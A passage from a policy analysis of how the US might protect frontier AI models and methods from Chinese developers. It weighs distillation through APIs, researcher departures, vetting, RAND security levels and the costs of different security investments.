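Sokhansanj wants the government to measure the harm from distillation before it adds restrictions. He suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. One of his reasons for doubting the harm was that DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, seemed to have used Claude very little. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was far higher, which weakens that argument. His case for measuring the harm first still holds, because nobody has measured what DeepSeek gained from Claude's answers.

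Just Security's analysis supports sanctions but accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. It supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act partly because the bill would require the government to investigate this and report its findings. Congress could require that assessment without adopting the bill's sanctions, which would answer much of Sokhansanj's objection.

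In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert worries that a campaign against Chinese companies will damage open research. Universities and small developers often train on the outputs of stronger models because they cannot afford to produce comparable data. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open chatbots, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, so the administration does not intend to ban it. The risk to research depends on how the rules define illegitimate distillation. A rule against fraudulent accounts and evading bans would leave most academic projects alone, but a rule against any training that breaks a provider's terms could cover many of them.

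The AI Cyber Defense Act would leave this definition to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, working with industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The companies that would gain most from a broad definition would therefore help write it, although the resulting standards would be voluntary.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) goes further and treats the whole campaign as competition policy. It argues that US developers have spent billions of dollars on training and want the government to protect them from cheaper rivals. It also accuses them of a double standard, citing Cursor's Composer 2, but that example is weak because Moonshot had published the underlying model's weights for others to build on. US companies do have a commercial motive,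 but they could still be right about distillation. The paper also concedes that US measures could raise Chinese developers' costs and leave them short of good synthetic data for a while, which fits the view that losing access to American models would set them back temporarily.

### Restricting where researchers can work

Governments have less control over what people remember. California prevents employers from enforcing non-compete clauses, but the federal government can restrict certain kinds of work. In October 2022 it began requiring US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese facilities make advanced chips. The rule does not generally cover someone who joins Tencent to train language models. The government could write a similar rule for frontier AI, but it would not cover Chinese citizens without US permanent residence once they had gone home,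 and many of the people most likely to leave are probably in that group.

Security vetting is meant to identify risky employees before they get access to secrets. This is hard when very few people are a risk. Suppose that 1 per cent of the roughly 3,700 top researchers with Chinese degrees in the US would take secrets to China, and that vetting catches half of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. At these invented rates, vetting would catch about 18 people and wrongly flag about 183 honest ones, some of whom might then accept a job in China and take their experience with them. Vetting does less harm if it covers everyone with access to the most valuable secrets, whatever their nationality, and if people who fail lose that access but keep their jobs.

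Visa restrictions can keep foreign researchers from joining domestic labs in the first place. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which US technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Keeping Chinese researchers out reduces the number who could later return to China with an American lab's methods, but it also deprives US labs of people they depend on and gives Chinese developers more graduates to hire.

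### Does a hostile climate drive people away?

The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and several of those cases collapsed. *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024), a brief from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the US rose by 75 per cent after the programme began. Two-thirds of those who left went to China.

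*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with stronger feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who thought about leaving may not do so. China was offering scientists better jobs and funding over the same period, so the prosecutions may explain only part of the rise in departures.

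AI researchers seem to have been harder to drive away. Most of those Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025 stayed at US institutions, even though the China Initiative was running for about half of that period. High pay and access to chips may have outweighed the hostility. The hostility may matter more to students choosing where to study, such as the Tsinghua engineers who now apply less often for US doctorates.

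The US could instead make it easier for foreign researchers to stay. Its laws limit people born in any one country to about 7 per cent of employment-based green cards each year, so Chinese applicants can wait years for permanent residence. A faster route for researchers at frontier developers would remove one reason to leave. It would also make more of them subject to any future US rule on working for Chinese companies, at least while they remained permanent residents.

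### China's limits on its own researchers

China has also reportedly tried to stop knowledge from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent held their passports. Neither report shows how many people such limits cover now.

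These limits may help Chinese developers keep their staff and methods, but they make it harder for researchers to meet foreign colleagues and hear about unpublished work. They could also slow the return of Chinese researchers from America, because anyone who might want to go back there has good reason to hesitate before joining a company that could take their passport.

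## Where should security money go?

Governments have few ways to stop researchers from leaving or to recall answers that providers have already sold, so protection depends mostly on developers. A developer can spend money on guarding its weights, protecting its algorithmic secrets and keeping the people who know them, or defending its API. The right balance depends partly on how much security costs and especially on how much it slows research, both of which outsiders know only roughly.

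### What the higher security levels cost

The tables in RAND's 2024 study don't give prices, but they show how quickly the effort grows from one security level (SL) to the next. The first two levels consist mostly of good practice for any technology company, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and guarded data centres. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the other. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight. At SL4, a developer also vets its investors, employs people who can find unknown software flaws, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. At SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

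Some security measures take years to put in place. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading labs, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as shielded buildings, screened staff and more secure chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection. Chip makers need years to change this, so developers have to ask for the change long before they need it.

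Dollar estimates are scarce. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need "tens of billions in funding". The essay gives no breakdown, so the sum may include chips and buildings that a developer would have bought anyway. US companies plan to invest far more than that, hundreds of billions of dollars each year, mostly in AI data centres, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Adding $30 billion for security over three years to investment of $300 billion a year would raise the total by about 3 per cent. IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, so waiting will probably raise the price.

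A developer or government could start smaller, with data centres that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building such facilities to SL5 and concludes that this could be done today with proven technology. Some of their links would be physically able to carry data in only one direction. Users would have to accept fixed software and limited connections, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. This conclusion is more hopeful than RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5, but the centres would not protect a model during training.

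Slower research could be a bigger loss than the money spent on the buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints from the third level of their scale for algorithmic secrets, and the fourth and fifth levels to change how the whole organisation works. In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force goes further and predicts "prohibitive productivity costs" if AI companies divide up information as strictly as secret US government programmes do. Neither source gives a percentage for the slowdown.

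If security slows a US developer's progress by a fraction s for a year while Chinese developers keep their pace, the US lead shrinks by 12 × s months. In the main example above, hardening preserved 2.2 months of lead a year, so an 18 per cent slowdown would cancel the benefit. If a thief gets only one copy, which goes out of date, hardening preserves about one month, and an 8 per cent slowdown would cancel the benefit. Protection that stops very few state attacks preserves only 0.2 months, so a 2 per cent slowdown would be too much. It would take larger slowdowns to cancel the benefit if slower US progress also slowed the Chinese developers who learn from it.

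Responding to an attack also takes time away from research. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a company loses computing time when it shuts down machines to contain an intruder. Shutting down 100,000 chips that would each rent for $3 an hour (both figures are invented) would cost $7.2 million a day. A manager who is unsure whether an alarm is real has a strong reason to keep the machines running.

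### Which measures narrow which routes?

The next table rates the main kinds of protection against each route. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Theft of secrets | Distillation | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Large effect | None | None | None |
| Fewer people with access to the weights | Large effect | Small effect | None | None |
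| Secure staff devices and office networks | Some effect | Large effect | None | None |
| Staff vetting and monitoring | Some effect | Some effect | None | Could cause more |
| Compartmented projects | Some effect | Large effect | None | Leavers know less, but more may leave |
| Customer checks and traffic monitoring | Small effect | None | Some effect | None |
| Better pay and working conditions | Some effect | Some effect | None | Fewer |

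Measures that protect the weights also have to cover checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training in case a run fails. A checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as good as the finished model, and FAI finds that existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough.

Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less with the restricted interfaces required at SL3.

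Securing laptops, office networks and internal chat protects the secrets stored there and makes it harder for an intruder to steal a password that leads to the weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick. Fixing these weaknesses is cheap compared with building an SL5 data centre. AI tools also need securing, since a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show employees work from projects they should not see.

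A developer cannot properly protect its secrets while neglecting its weights, because a thief can infer from the weights some of the methods used to produce them. Protecting the weights depends less on protecting the secrets, since a company can isolate its weights even if its staff discuss their best ideas on insecure phones.

Isolating the internal network can also prevent distillation from stolen outputs. The SL5 standard counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a thief could train another model on them. If an unreleased model has written millions of worked solutions for its developer's own use, someone who copied those files could distil the model without querying it.

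Better pay and working conditions would mainly reduce departures, but they might also reduce theft, since RAND lists disgruntled employees among the likely thieves. Paying 100 key researchers an extra $2 million a year would cost $200 million, a small sum compared with tens of billions for data centres. The extra pay might not keep people who want to run their own laboratory or live nearer their families.

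Spending a lot on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for ignoring another. Suppose that in a given year a state has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weights by hacking, 15 per cent through an insider and 5 per cent by breaking in. If it tries all three and the attempts are independent, it has about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even perfect protection against hacking would leave a 19 per cent chance, and more if the state moved its hacking budget into bribery.

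### Measures that work against each other

Compartments slow research because AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas. Someone working on training data may have found the cause of a problem that is holding up the reinforcement learning team, but neither side will find out if they cannot talk to each other. At the fifth level for secrets, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

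Strict rules can also drive away the people whose knowledge they protect. The fourth level requires staff to report certain relationships, take compulsory holidays and submit publications for review. It also allows remote work only from approved places. The fifth ends remote work on the protected methods and includes living quarters on site. A researcher with several job offers could choose a less restrictive employer. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside their data centres, and thinks US security clearances take too long for the industry.

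Milder compartments have some of the same advantages at much lower cost. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. If a company divides its recipe among five projects, and few people know more than one, a rival has to recruit from all five to get the whole recipe. Determined colleagues will still talk, but an employee who leaves would probably know less than one who had read everything on a shared drive.

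Vetting presents a similar problem. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, considers thorough vetting and monitoring essential to guard against insiders, and suggests that Congress remove the obstacles to it in state employment law. She also wants vetting to identify particular people who should not have access, because US companies would lose a lot of talent under broad measures against immigrants.

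Isolation conflicts with how developers train large models. The SL5 standard confines each store of protected weights to one building and limits how much data may leave over a network. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. A training run that spans several data centres might become impossible, or might have to exchange its updates once a day by courier. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft guidance in which NIST, the US standards agency, also identifies the links between data centres as a weakness.

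An isolated network also cannot serve customers. The SL5 standard covers training and internal use, and Thiergart leaves open whether a company could run a public service at that level. The strongest protection therefore suits models that a developer uses only internally. A model offered to customers needs an outside connection and is easier to steal.

### Three ways to rank the spending

Protecting the weights first makes sense because a thief who takes them has the whole model, and the theft cannot be undone. RAND's examples are Meta's language model, which leaked online in 2023, and arguably a later leak from the French company Mistral AI. Weights are also easier to protect than secrets, but the work takes so long that a developer who waits for proof of an attack will start too late.

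This case gets stronger as models take over AI research. The SL5 standard's main use case is a lab close to fully automating its research, when its best model may be worth more to the company for internal use than as a product. Thiergart adds that protection would matter even if China had caught up, because evenly matched rivals have more reason to sabotage each other. A company this close to automating its research might never regain its position if a damaged model set it back by weeks.

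Those who would spend first on secrets and people argue, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in 2024, that a training recipe outlasts any single model and is already at risk. Experts at RAND's workshop on secrets repeatedly said the most serious threat was human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted employees and casual conversations that reveal too much. The first steps against it are inexpensive, and many also protect the weights.

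Defending APIs first would address a leak that is already happening. Outsiders can only guess how likely China is to steal a leading model, but Chinese researchers have published papers about training on US models' answers. NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation significantly shortens Chinese developers' timelines, and all three immediate actions they recommend concern distillation. API defences also work within weeks, and providers can see at least some of the effect in their own traffic, whereas a company that prevents a theft of its weights may never find out that anyone tried.

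It is less clear how much these defences help the US keep its lead. According to SCSP, the US lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The lead grew while, the agencies say, Chinese developers were running large distillation campaigns. SCSP cautions that benchmarks cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. Toner thinks that a narrow focus on distillation could do harm, for instance if companies diverted resources from finding Chinese cyberattacks to finding distillers. She prefers measures that help with both, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

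### What each ranking has to assume

A simple comparison shows how much the order depends on theft risk and lag. The starting example makes these assumptions for one year:

- Hardening lowers the chance that China steals the best model by 20 percentage points, and a theft would cost 11 months of lead.
- Better protection of secrets lowers the chance that a complete recipe leaks by 20 points. The recipe is 12 months ahead of the rival's own, which makes it worth 4.6 months.
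- Distillation saves Chinese developers four months, and API defences cut this by half.

The table gives the months of lead that each kind of spending would preserve on average.

| Assumptions | Weights | Secrets | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Hardening stops very few state attacks (2 points) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| The recipe is 24 months ahead, and protection lowers the chance of a leak by 40 points | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
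| Distillation saves only one month | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Spending on weight security first makes sense only if there is a real chance of theft, hardening can reduce that chance, and a theft would erase a large lead. China must also have enough chips to make good use of the stolen weights. Distillation can still be important, as long as distilled models lag substantially behind the originals.

Spending on secrets first requires the most favourable assumptions. The secret methods must stay well ahead of what rivals can discover themselves, and rivals must have enough computing power to use them. Most leaks must also be preventable by security, as hacking and document theft are. If secrets leak mainly through lawful job changes, better document controls will do little, and the money should go towards retaining staff. A complete recipe is also unlikely to leak all at once, so the figures for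 secrets are probably too high.

Spending on API defences first can be right even if theft is quite likely, provided that hardening would not prevent the theft. But distillation must save Chinese developers several months, and the defences must hold. If distillers move to another provider with a model nearly as good, the defences may add far less to the US lead than the two months in the table.

In the starting example, securing the weights and defending the API bring almost the same benefit. API defences would still be the better buy, because software and a few hundred staff cost much less than a new kind of data centre. This comparison does not consider harms unrelated to the gap or who would pay.

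### Who has reason to pay?

API providers have a strong reason of their own to spend a good deal on defences, because they lose money when a rival uses their models' answers to build a cheaper competing product. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their API defences in 2026 although no law required it, and Anthropic turned away paying traffic to do so. They may still spend less than would be best for the country, since other US companies also benefit from a longer American lead.

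A state that steals weights may harm the company much less than it harms everyone else. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model for hacking takes no customers from the developer, and the victims of the hacking suffer the damage. Nevo makes the same point about sabotage, noting that a backdoor a foreign state plants for wartime use does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

Nevo's second reason to expect too little spending is competition. A US company that accepts slower research for better security may fall behind a US rival that does not. He cites two safety policies from 2025 as evidence. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security level for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Both companies may have been doing more than they promised.

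The next table uses invented figures to show how private and public priorities can differ. It gives the expected benefit of spending $100 million on each kind of defence.

| $100 million spent on | Benefit to the company | Benefit to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| API defences | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Weight security | $60 million | $900 million | $960 million |

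The company gets back three times what it spends on API defences but loses $40 million on weight security. It will therefore spend on API defences, and its shareholders would probably object otherwise. But for the country as a whole, weight security is more than twice as valuable as API defences.

A government with $100 million of its own should therefore favour weight security, even though the company gets a higher return from API defences. Paying for the API defences would mostly replace money the company was going to spend anyway. If the government instead paid the company a little over $40 million towards weight security, the company would have reason to provide the rest, and everyone else would gain $900 million in expected benefits. This conclusion depends on the size of the harm to others. If hardening would not stop a state, or if a stolen model would do little damage, the $900 million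 benefit disappears and the government has no case for paying.

### Subsidies, mandates and other inducements

If governments pay for security, AI companies, which are among the richest in the world, might stop paying for protection they would otherwise have bought. Governments can reduce this problem by funding things that no single company would buy. Nevo proposes research into tamper-resistant hardware, whose results every developer could use. He also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

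His largest proposal is for the government to own the SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. That would settle who pays to build them. But a developer would have to keep its most valuable model in a facility it did not own, and might worry about how much control the government would gain over it.

A mandate would make companies pay for their own security and would stop a careless US developer from gaining an advantage over a careful one. It would not slow Chinese developers, so an overly strict rule could still reduce the US lead. A mandate also needs a standard that inspectors can check companies against, and such standards are still new for AI. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). RAND has also examined how regulators enforce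 security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, which could help a government design a mandate.

Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These might appeal to developers because power and permits limit how fast they can expand. They would cost the government less cash than a subsidy, but might leave other electricity users or a data centre's neighbours worse off.

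Cheap measures that protect both weights and secrets should come first, and developers can reasonably pay for them. Developers can also pay for most API defences, with the government helping them share information. Public money is most useful for hardware and buildings that take years to prepare. Nevo argues that preparing them does not slow AI research, since developers need not use them until a model becomes important enough. This limits the country's losses if the threat turns out to be small, though it would still have paid for the buildings.

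Small SL5 centres that only run models seem like the best place to start. They would show how much this level of security costs, and how much it slows down the people working under it, before anyone spends tens of billions on larger centres. Nevo adds that they could also house a model if its developer discovers only after training that it is too dangerous to keep anywhere else.
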